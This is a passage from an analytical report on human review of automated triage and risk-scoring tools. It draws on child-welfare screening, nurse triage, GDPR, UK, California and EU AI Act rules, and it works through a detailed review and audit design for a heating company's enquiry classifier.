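Norway's emergency medical centres have to answer 90% of emergency calls within ten seconds. Dispatchers interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (2024) felt that this target and a heavy workload forced them to keep calls short. They asked less about medical history and medicines, and had less time to consult a colleague or the doctor on call. An earlier study in Oslo found that when dispatchers missed a stroke, the median assessment lasted 55 seconds. Haste may have caused some of those misses, but dispatchers also finish quickly when they have already settled on a harmless explanation. A classifier run on the same short call would not recover the missing facts.

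Workload can make staff more or less likely to follow a score. One Allegheny screener said they followed the tool more when in a hurry, which fits the experiment in which time pressure made pathology experts more open to an AI system's recommendations. But a supervisor decided against investigating a family with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers, who had complained about investigations they considered needless. Another employee thought the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if it simply followed the tool.

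Software does not always reduce the workload. *English general practice in a period of change* (2026) cites research in which digital work stressed staff and strained their relationships, but also an analysis in which online access with triage effectively managed patient demand.

### Blame

In Allegheny County, an analytics team holds monthly meetings about how often staff override the rule on mandatory investigations. Nobody told Kawakami and colleagues of a fixed limit on overrides, but some staff believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. Some admitted agreeing with a high score against their own judgement, and one of them explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

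Overriding the tool also meant more work, because staff had to write down their reasons. The tool's designers intended this to encourage reflection, but staff found it tedious. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says supervisors override the tool regularly. They might do so more often if overrides weren't counted, and logs don't include the overrides that staff decided against.

UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tried to remove this fear when it introduced KATE, software that recommends a level on the Emergency Severity Index, an American triage scale. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that the group began a pilot at two emergency departments in February 2023. Experienced nurses worried about the software's mistakes and their own liability. Managers worked with the nurses' union and assured nurses that they would have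 the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE. That promise does not settle who is responsible when KATE and the nurse both underestimate how urgently a patient needs care.

*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026) reports an association between nurses' willingness to use AI triage and psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without punishment. This is weak support for promises like the one at UMass Memorial, because an association doesn't show that a promise would change anyone's mind, and a nurse who intends to use the software may still use it badly.

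Fear of blame also affects who agrees to an interview. *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* (2023) draws on interviews with ten ambulance call-takers who volunteered to discuss cardiac arrest calls. One of the researchers was a manager at their call centre, and the paper acknowledges that others may have stayed away because they feared for their jobs. Interviews with a small group of volunteers can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. If none of the volunteers mentions pressure from management, that is weak evidence that no such pressure exists.

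### Unclear authority

*Integrating AI-based triage in primary care* (Larsson, Siira and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2023 with 14 Swedish doctors, nurses and other staff. The software they used questioned patients online, rated the urgency of each case and suggested possible diagnoses. The staff considered using it optional and tended to rely more on what patients had written in their own words than on the software's summary. One nurse always checked the guidelines from an earlier job at the national triage service.

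Reading the patient's own words is sensible, and at the heating company it is how a clerk would notice the headaches. But if each staff member decides privately how much weight to give the urgency rating, two patients with the same rating may wait different lengths of time depending on who opens the case. Larsson and colleagues did not compare the staff's decisions with what happened to the patients, so the interviews can't show whether the staff were right to discount the software.

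Managers supplied the names of possible participants, and 14 of the 15 people the researchers approached took part. Managers might be expected to suggest enthusiasts, so the participants' criticisms are somewhat more convincing than their praise would have been.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 emergency nurses in China for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Uncertain boundaries were a theme here too, although the nurses thought AI triage could reduce work pressure. The problem is older than AI. Receptionists at doctors' surgeries help decide what should happen to patients next, typically without structured support, according to the review *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist* (2025). A receptionist whose job description doesn't mention judging urgency may hesitate to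 overrule software that the practice bought to judge it.

### Little feedback on outcomes

Allegheny County told its screeners little about how the model worked so that they wouldn't adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The screeners experimented instead, betting informally on the next score and sometimes running a report with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed.

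Many of the screeners' conclusions were right, such as that repeated reports about a family raised the score. But some thought adding people to a report always raised it, when a larger number of children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that the new allegation made no difference, then watched the score rise after adding allegations of neglect and drug use.

Guessing games of this kind teach screeners to predict the score, but to learn when it is wrong, they would need to hear what investigators found. Screeners could report doubtful scores to the people who maintained the tool, but several said the replies were unhelpful or only explained why the score was correct, and some stopped reporting.

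Staff who don't get regular feedback on a tool's scores can end up judging it by one dramatic case. In the first few weeks of using KATE at UMass Memorial, a nurse disagreed with its rating of how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. Ken Shanahan, a senior director there, told TechTarget that the nurses "were definitely sold at that point".

A single case deserves much less weight. Suppose a nurse thinks it equally likely that KATE is right in 60% of disagreements or in 80%. If KATE is right in one disagreement, the probability that the 80% figure is correct rises from 50% to 57% (0.8/(0.8 + 0.6)). The nurse should now expect KATE to be right in about 71% of future disagreements, up from 70%.

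Dramatic cases are also a biased sample. When a nurse correctly rejects a rating that is too urgent, the patient waits and nothing memorable happens. Nurses who learn mainly from emergencies could therefore come to trust KATE's urgent ratings too much, until a well-publicised mistake makes them trust the ratings too little. Hospitals could correct this by regularly showing nurses the outcomes of a random sample of cases where nurses and KATE disagreed.

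The seizure story comes from a manager who helped introduce the software, not from the nurse. Shanahan also said that the accuracy of triage levels had risen from about 55% to between 65% and 70%, but the article doesn't explain who judged it. The article also gives no override rates from before and after the seizure, so the reported change in the nurses' behaviour is only an impression.

### Loss of practice

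People who seldom judge a case without a score may get worse at it, though none of these studies measured this directly. Cheng and Chouldechova found that newer screeners followed the score more closely than those who had worked without it, but that alone doesn't show that the newer screeners were worse at judging cases. Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies with high staff turnover to look for ways to preserve the knowledge of experienced staff.

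Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. They still often discussed surprising scores with one another, but they had fewer critical discussions about the tool itself. They attributed these changes to habit and to feeling that nobody listened, not to losing skill. The county could distinguish these explanations by withholding the score from screeners in a small random sample of reports, while a supervisor who could see the score checked that no child was in danger. If long-serving screeners had lost skill, their unaided decisions would be worse than decisions on similar reports from before 2016.

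Staff can also lose knowledge that a skills test wouldn't measure. According to the review of receptionists' work, receptionists may know less about individual patients when practices share resources across a network. A receptionist who remembers that a patient never complains may recognise an emergency in a mildly worded message, but the software lacks this information.

### Scores that predict something else

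The Allegheny tool now predicts whether a court will remove a child from home within two years, but screeners mostly ask whether the child is safe today. A staff member raised this difference during the original evaluation, noting that "risk" meant future reports or foster care to the tool's designers but imminent serious harm to the people answering the phone.

Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report about a child who was already in custody. The family had a long history with the county and scored 20, the maximum. The screener wanted to close the report because the child wasn't in the home, so a visit there would not make the child safer. The score may have been an accurate prediction, but it didn't help the screener decide whether to close the report.

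This mismatch complicates claims about whether staff or the tool is more accurate. Cheng and colleagues compared what staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. Judged by later reports and removals, which the tool predicted at the time, the automatic policy would have been right 51.0% of the time and staff were right 46.5% of the time. But staff weren't trying to predict those events. Staff pointed out that separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly out of spite, and that a child may enter foster care after a family quarrel without any abuse.

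Under the automatic policy, the investigation rate would also have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with an actual gap of 9 points. Staff said they looked at each case as a whole and made allowances for families whose long records reflected poverty or biased reporting. That may be how they narrowed the gap, but the interviews can't confirm it because they took place years after the decisions and concerned a later version of the tool.

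Staff can also use the objection that a score measures the wrong thing as an excuse to ignore any score. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Vaithianathan and colleagues in which children with higher scores had more hospital admissions for injuries, so the prediction is somewhat relevant to safety. Some screeners accepted that a longer-term view could complement their own, but didn't know how to combine the two. The Colorado teams, whose score covered only the family's past, had a clearer division of labour.

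Ambulance dispatchers face a similar mismatch even without AI. *Stewarding scarce response capacity* (Hill, Lederman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 dispatchers in Sweden, where each patient gets a priority level. That level describes one patient, but the dispatcher also has to keep an ambulance within reach of whoever calls next. Dispatchers sometimes let a less urgent patient wait beyond the target time, or waited for a nearer ambulance that would soon be free. If software ranked patients by urgency alone, its log would record some of these decisions as overrides, even though the dispatcher might agree with the ranking.

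### What staff say and what they do

One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation. While the researchers were watching, the same screener saw a high score and switched from closing a report to recommending an investigation, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory. This case shows that a screener's sincere denial can be wrong, but the researchers saw screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool, too few to estimate how often this happens.

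People who distrust a score may still follow it. In the hiring experiment, biased recommendations influenced even participants who thought them poor. Conversely, nurses who say they are "sold" on a program may still overrule it whenever a patient looks well. When salespeople say they distrust lead scores, or Swedish clinicians say they prefer the patient's own words, a manager should check what they do before deciding whether they need more or less persuasion.

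Allegheny County may already be able to measure roughly how often screeners change their minds after seeing the score. At the time of the 2017 survey, screeners had to rate risk and safety before they ran the score, and the software then locked those ratings. One screener asked the county to remove the lock so that people could adjust their answers later. But the lock preserves a record of what the screener thought beforehand, which the county could compare with the final recommendation. The county could then ask screeners who changed their minds whether the score had persuaded them or they had felt obliged to follow it.

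## Legal requirements and the design of a review step

European, British and Californian rules distinguish a person who judges a case from one who only clicks "approve". None of them sets a minimum accuracy for the reviewer, so a company can comply and still miss many emergencies. The heating company needs to know when the law requires human review, and it also needs a review step that catches mistakes.

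### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Scoring and the CJEU Decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Organisations that make such decisions need safeguards. According to SCL's *Fully automated AI decision-making systems* (2019), these include the right to human intervention by someone with the authority and capability to change the decision.

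Adding a human reviewer doesn't always take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The German credit agency SCHUFA gives banks a score for how likely somebody is to repay a loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", even if bank staff took part. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who never invoke it.

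Intake software often comes from an outside supplier, and under this reasoning the supplier could be making automated decisions without dealing with a customer. But "draws strongly" does not specify a percentage, and a company whose clerks agree with the software at a high rate needs other evidence that they examine cases.

The penalties can be large. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the Dutch regulator's investigation. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the fine is the second-largest under European privacy law. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. The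 temporary deactivations are the most instructive part of the case for designing a review step, because drivers lost income while deactivated even though Uber could reverse the decision.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. A draft compromise among member states had dropped that change by March 2026, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi.

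### Britain's test and the candidates nobody reads

Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Automated individual decision-making*, applies the same test to law enforcement.

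The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, interprets those words in its draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer must consider the decision early enough to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to change the decision. They must also understand the system through suitable training and take the relevant data into account. They must do this for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so the details may change.

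The ICO has also examined how employers use recruitment software. Most employers told it their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that many of the decisions were solely automated in practice. In one case study, a manager could see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager read the answers of green candidates but only glanced at those of red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one.

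As with the heating company's cleared cases, nobody reads what red candidates wrote, because they were rated low. The ICO says employers can either review every candidate properly or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it.

Sending a price enquiry to the sales queue is not normally a significant decision, but it may be if the message describes an emergency, because the ICO takes into account effects on health and on access to essential services. According to the draft, an organisation that can't reliably tell which people a decision significantly affects should apply the safeguards to everyone. The heating company missed 15 emergencies, so it can't reliably make that distinction.

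Reading all 9,420 cleared messages at a minute each would take 157 hours a week. A safeguard that takes less staff time is an immediate reply: "Our software has treated your message as a sales enquiry. If anyone feels unwell, switch off the boiler, go outside and ring this number." Unlike a polite acknowledgement, this reply would alert senders to a misclassification while there was still time to correct it. Nobody has tested how many people would act on it.

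Under the draft guidance, tighter restrictions also apply to significant automated decisions that use special category data. This includes health data, so symptoms such as headaches probably qualify. The company would then need either explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest condition. Having a person make the decision may be simpler.

### California's narrower rules

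California adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, which covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the test for human involvement, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision.

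An earlier draft of the rules also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the definition to simplify implementation for businesses. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods and services" from the list of significant decisions, which now covers finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and excludes advertising. The rules could apply to a clinic that used software to refuse patients, but probably not to a heating company that used it to sort enquiries.

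Businesses covered by the rules must let consumers opt out of automated decisions unless an exception applies, such as offering an appeal to a person. If few people appeal, as the plaintiffs allege in the UnitedHealth case, a business could qualify for this exception and still learn about very few of its mistakes.

### The EU AI Act

The data protection rules above concern decisions about individuals, while the EU's AI Act also regulates the design of certain "high-risk" systems. Point 5(d) of its Annex III, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, or triages emergency patients. It focuses on public emergency services, so a heating company's enquiry desk probably falls outside it. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under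 the AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, emergency triage systems "may qualify" as high-risk, so the classification of individual products is open to argument.

These duties don't apply yet because an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. For systems listed in Annex III, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

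The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since wrong advice lowered physicians' scores in the trial by Qazi and colleagues even though the physicians had AI training.

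Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

The organisation using the system must also give overseers competence, training, authority and support under Article 26(2), according to *EU AI Act human oversight*. This division of duties leaves a gap, because the provider must design the system for awareness of automation bias, but the organisation using it sets the workload, which also affects how carefully clerks check.

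### Four common tests

| Test | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | UK draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understand the system's abilities and limits | Training in its logic, outputs, limits and risks | Know how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | Tools for interpreting the output | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information |
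| Authority | Disregard, reverse or stop | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Time | No minimum | Before the decision takes effect | No minimum |

None of these rules specifies how long a review must take. Time still matters legally, because nobody can analyse a file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on the average claim. A company will have better evidence of review if it records when a clerk opened a message and when they decided, not just the click.

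Reviewers need the authority to override the software in practice as well as in their job description. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that the regulator wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for an override. It also wanted organisations to watch for reviewers who routinely agreed with the software and couldn't show that they had assessed the case. Some of Allegheny County's screeners feared exceeding an unspoken limit on overrides, so they would have lacked that confidence through no fault of their own.

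Compliance remains difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. The heating company can set its own standard by measuring how many emergencies its clerks find.

### Ranking the handoffs

The procedure below is for the company's 10,000 weekly enquiries, of which the classifier flags 580 and clears 9,420. The software should check for danger separately from intent and sales value, so that a message mentioning a headache is still flagged if it also asks for a price. The company then ranks the possible outcomes for a message by how much harm a mistake would cause and whether anyone could undo it.

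| Handoff | Harm if wrong | Can the company undo it? | If no one reviews it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending safety advice | Brief worry | Yes | The advice goes out at once |
| Sending an engineer | Another household waits longer | Partly | The on-call engineer phones the customer |
| Leaving a message in the sales queue | A family may breathe carbon monoxide all weekend | Not after someone falls ill | The message stays open to audit |
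| Closing an enquiry without a reply | Nobody reads it again | Only if the customer writes again | The enquiry stays open |
| Reporting a customer to the police | An unjustified investigation | Hardly | A supervisor decides |

The last column determines what kind of approval each handoff needs. In Baum and Laux's terms, a closure or a police report needs a gate, so that nothing happens until a person acts, while an emergency flag needs a switch, so that help goes ahead unless a clerk stops it. Using a gate for emergency flags could delay help for a poisoned family while the clerk is at lunch, and using a switch for police reports could send officers to an innocent customer because the clerk was too busy to intervene.

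### What the clerk sees and does

The clerk opens the customer's original message, or the recording if the customer phoned, with any earlier visits and faults beside it. For flagged cases, the screen highlights the relevant words and adds a neutral note such as "Mentions headaches", but doesn't recommend a queue. The clerk sees the classifier's score only after choosing a queue. This order lets the clerk reconsider and leaves a record of their initial choice.

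Moving a message up to the emergency queue takes one click and no explanation, but dismissing an emergency flag takes two people. A second clerk reads the message without seeing the first clerk's decision, and an engineer phones the customer if either clerk considers it urgent. The second clerk's list should include some messages whose flags the first clerk approved, because otherwise the second clerk would know that the first had dismissed every flag on the list.

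Making upgrades easy could overload the engineers, who can handle 300 visits a week. A clerk who fears blame might upgrade every doubtful case. The company should therefore count unnecessary upgrades as well as missed emergencies, and have an engineer phone the customer before driving out. A call takes a few minutes, and the engineer can ask about symptoms the customer didn't mention.

### Minutes, staffing and late reviews

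Suppose a flagged message takes two minutes to review and a cleared message takes one minute to audit. Real times will differ, so the company should measure its own. It could have clerks judge the same kind of message under different time limits, then set the time allowed at the point where more time stops improving their decisions.

| Weekly task | Messages | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First reading of flagged messages | 580 | 19.3 |
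| Second reading of dismissed flags | 454 | 15.1 |
| Audit of cleared messages | 500 | 8.3 |
| Total | | 42.8 |

This is roughly one full-time job, but one full-time clerk can't do it, because emergencies also arrive at night and in bunches. On average there are only three or four flags an hour. On the first cold Monday of the winter there may be many more. With one clerk taking the first readings, the simple queueing model behind the earlier waiting times gives these results:

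| Flags per hour | Share of the clerk's time | Average wait | Flags waiting over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | 4% |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 29% |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes | 74% |

The wait stays short because the clerk is busy only half the time, so a manager who cuts the clerk's hours to remove the spare time would lengthen the wait. The company should call in a second clerk when flags exceed 15 an hour, and fill quiet periods with audits, which the clerk can interrupt.

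If nobody has opened a flag after ten minutes, the system calls the on-call engineer, who phones the customer. Even if all 580 of the week's flags arrived in hours as busy as those in the first row of the table, only about 24 would reach the engineer unread. For police reports and closures, the system should alert a supervisor when a review is late, and the company should never treat a missing review as approval.

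### How many cleared messages to audit

If the company draws n of the 9,420 cleared messages at random, the chance of including at least one of the 15 missed emergencies is approximately

1 − (1 − n/9,420)¹⁵.

For this to reach 95%, n has to be about 1,700. Reading that many messages would take 28 hours a week. If the auditor recognises only 90% of the emergencies in the sample, n rises to about 1,900.

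Even this large audit would find only about three emergencies in an average week. Three are enough to prove that the classifier misses some, but not to estimate precisely how many. If the auditor finds three, the true number among the cleared messages could be between about 5 and 45 (95% confidence interval), so the classifier's sensitivity could be between 65% and 94%.

A small audit that finds nothing provides even less reassurance. After reading 300 random messages without finding an emergency, the company could rule out only a miss rate above 1%, or about 94 missed emergencies in the week. A manager could truthfully report "no errors found" even if the classifier were missing half the emergencies.

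### Sampling by score

The company can reduce the reading needed to find a missed emergency by concentrating on messages just below the threshold. Suppose 9 of the 15 missed emergencies are among the 1,000 cleared messages with the highest scores. Reading 300 of those 1,000 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, with less than a fifth of the reading that the random audit requires.

Each week the auditor also reads a random sample of 200 of the remaining 8,420 low-scoring messages, because the classifier gives its lowest scores to emergencies it doesn't recognise at all, perhaps including messages from customers who write "dizzy". Most weeks the sample will contain no emergency, but if there are 6 among the 8,420 messages every week, the auditor has about a 98% chance of finding at least one within six months.

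To estimate the total number of misses, the company has to weight each emergency it finds by the number of messages in that group divided by the number it reviewed. An emergency found among the 1,000 high-scoring messages, of which it reviewed 300, counts as about 3.3 misses. One found among the 8,420 low-scoring messages, of which it reviewed 200, counts as about 42. Because a single find among the low-scoring messages changes the estimate so much, the company should combine many weeks of results before drawing conclusions.

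The week's audit should also include planted cases. Adding 45 old emergencies would make about one message in eleven urgent and measure the auditor's sensitivity to within about nine percentage points. Some of the planted cases should be emergencies that earlier audits found, since the ones the classifier flagged are probably easier to spot. The auditing should be done every day, because finding the boiler message a month late would improve only the statistics, and the family needs it found on Friday evening.

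Reviewers can't tell from a message what the customer left out, so the company should also phone a small random sample of customers a few days after their messages are cleared, including those who bought nothing. The caller should ask whether anyone felt unwell or found a fault. Engineers' reports from later sales visits are cheaper, but they cover only customers who agreed to a visit.

### What to measure

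In an average week the first clerk dismisses 454 of the 580 flags, an override rate of 78%, and 98% of those dismissals are correct. The override rate alone could wrongly suggest that the clerk ignores the software, so the company has to use second readings and follow-up calls to separate correct overrides from incorrect ones.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect dismissals of flags | Blind second readings and follow-up calls |
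| Correct and incorrect upgrades | Results of the engineers' calls and visits |
| Missed emergencies among cleared messages | Weighted audits, combined over several weeks |
| Emergencies the reviewer recognises | Old emergencies mixed into the audit |
| Delay | Time to first opening and to the engineer's call, with the longest waits as well as the average |
| Results by group | Matched test messages, then audits of each group |

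Differences between groups take longest to detect in ordinary records. If one customer in ten writes in a second language, that group may have only ten emergencies a week. The company can detect a difference sooner by writing 50 emergency test messages in two versions, one in standard English and one as a less fluent customer might write it. If the classifier flags 45 of the standard versions and only 35 of the others, the company should send all messages from less fluent customers to a clerk until somebody fixes the problem.

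### When to suspend the classifier

The company should set its triggers before it starts, because after a good month nobody will want to switch the software off. Four triggers would cover the main failures. The figures come from the invented example, so each organisation would have to calculate its own.

The company should stop the classifier the same day it finds a broken input. Every week, someone recalculates 20 scores from the original messages and records, and any unexplained difference is enough reason to stop it. The company then rereads everything the classifier has cleared since the last successful check. A weekly check like this might have exposed Allegheny County's software fault much sooner.

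Finding eight or more emergencies in the weekly audit is another trigger for suspension. If the classifier works as expected, the audit contains about three, and eight or more would turn up by chance less than once in a hundred weeks. If the number of missed emergencies triples, as it would in the cold week described earlier, the audit has a 62% chance of reaching eight in the first week and an 85% chance of doing so within two weeks. A lower threshold would lead to faster suspension when misses rise, but also to more needless suspensions.

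If the first clerk recognises too few of the flagged emergencies, the review should stop while the classifier keeps running. When a missed emergency is as bad as 19 needless call-outs, review does more harm than good if the clerk recognises less than about 72% of the flagged emergencies. Acting on every flag would then be better, provided enough engineers were available to phone every flagged customer.

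A death or serious injury should lead to an investigation within a day and a search for similar messages. It shouldn't automatically lead to permanent withdrawal of the classifier, since the error rate can't be estimated from one case and the clerks might have missed the message too.

Suspending the classifier would make late reviews even later, because the clerks would have to read all 10,000 messages. At a minute each, that takes 167 hours, and the company has about 43 hours of review time. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a stop button that brings them to a "safe state", but pressing it achieves little if nobody is available to read the messages. Before relying on suspension, the company has to arrange for about three more full-time clerks to be available at short notice and practise switching to manual review at least once.

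### Evidence and law behind each choice

| Choice | Basis | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer has the authority to override | Required by law for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027 | In the UK and California, a decision without it counts as automated |
| Person reviews before the decision takes effect | Required by law in the UK if the company claims human involvement in a significant decision | The guidance is still a draft |
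| Neutral note in place of a recommendation | Tested on simulated crisis calls | Also weakened the influence of unbiased advice |
| Decision before seeing the score | Tested, with mixed results | Helped when the software was wrong in a mock trial; no clear benefit among physicians |
| Original message and independent records | Inferred from Allegheny County | Nobody compared staff with and without the records |
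| Easy upgrades | Inferred | Screeners corrected low scores more readily than high ones |
| Blind second reading | Inferred from probability theory | The law requires two people only for some biometric identification |
| Two minutes per flag | Inferred | An experiment found that time pressure increases reliance, but it didn't test this figure |
| Help goes ahead after ten minutes | Inferred | The right limit depends on the emergency |
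| Old emergencies in the audit | Tested with pictures, inferred for messages | May increase false alarms |
| Sampling by score | Inferred from statistics | Spot checks don't count as meaningful involvement under the UK draft |
| Suspension triggers | Inferred; the ability to stop is required by law for high-risk EU systems | The law sets no error rates |

Most of the procedure is based on inference. The company could test the least certain parts in its own operations, for instance by showing clerks the score first in a random half of their shifts and comparing how many of the old emergencies they recognise in each half.

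### The objection that review gives false assurance

In a 2022 paper on policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring a reviewer anyway makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility. At the heating company, managers might buy a cheaper classifier because "a clerk checks everything", then blame the clerk for the family's poisoning.

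British and Californian law may strengthen this incentive. If a company can show human involvement, its decisions fall outside the rules on automated decisions, and it doesn't have to provide those safeguards. Most employers in the ICO's investigation believed their decisions fell outside the rules, and many were wrong. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. A customer could therefore lose the right to contest a decision even though nobody reviewed it.

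But the field studies show that reviewers can do the job. Screeners in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and children in Colorado had fewer hospital visits linked to harm when social workers could see a score. Those workers had information that the software lacked and more time than many intake clerks get. The objection is convincing when an organisation adds a reviewer without providing such information or enough time, or never measures what the reviewer catches.

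*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises Green's alternative, in which an institution must justify and evaluate a system before adopting it, then submit it to democratic review and approval. For a company, this could mean using old cases to show that its clerks can find the classifier's errors, and getting approval from someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the savings. That person could have questioned Cigna's 1.2-second reviews before they began. Prior approval can't replace audits, because it would not catch a database query that breaks a year later.

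### Deferral, narrower use or no classifier

If the clerks fail that test, the company can let the software make fewer decisions. One option is deferral, in which clerks handle every message the classifier is uncertain about. This works only if the classifier's uncertainty is informative, which was not true of the chatbots in the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues.

It is safer to limit the classifier by type of message. It might close requests for a copy of an invoice, if a separate check finds no sign of danger, and leave everything else to people. If 6,000 of the 10,000 weekly enquiries were this simple, clerks could read the other 4,000 in about 67 hours. The company would still audit the 6,000, since a customer asking for an invoice might also mention a symptom such as a headache.

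The software could also sort messages without clearing any. Clerks would read all of them, starting with the flagged ones, and an emergency the software missed would wait minutes or hours instead of until Monday. This saves no reading time, so it suits services that already read everything the same day and want to reach urgent cases sooner.

Working without a classifier would take the same 167 hours. Clerks who caught 90% of emergencies would miss 10 a week, while the full procedure would miss about 13, even if both clerks and the auditor were equally good and made independent errors. But clerks who wrongly escalated 10% of routine messages would send the engineers 990 needless calls, compared with about 144 under the procedure. If a missed emergency is as bad as 19 needless call-outs, working without the classifier is better only if clerks wrongly escalate less than about 2% of routine messages.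 They would also have to keep finding 90% of emergencies when only one message in a hundred is urgent, which the visual search experiments give reason to doubt. The company can test this before it signs a contract for the software by having clerks read a few thousand old messages without any labels.
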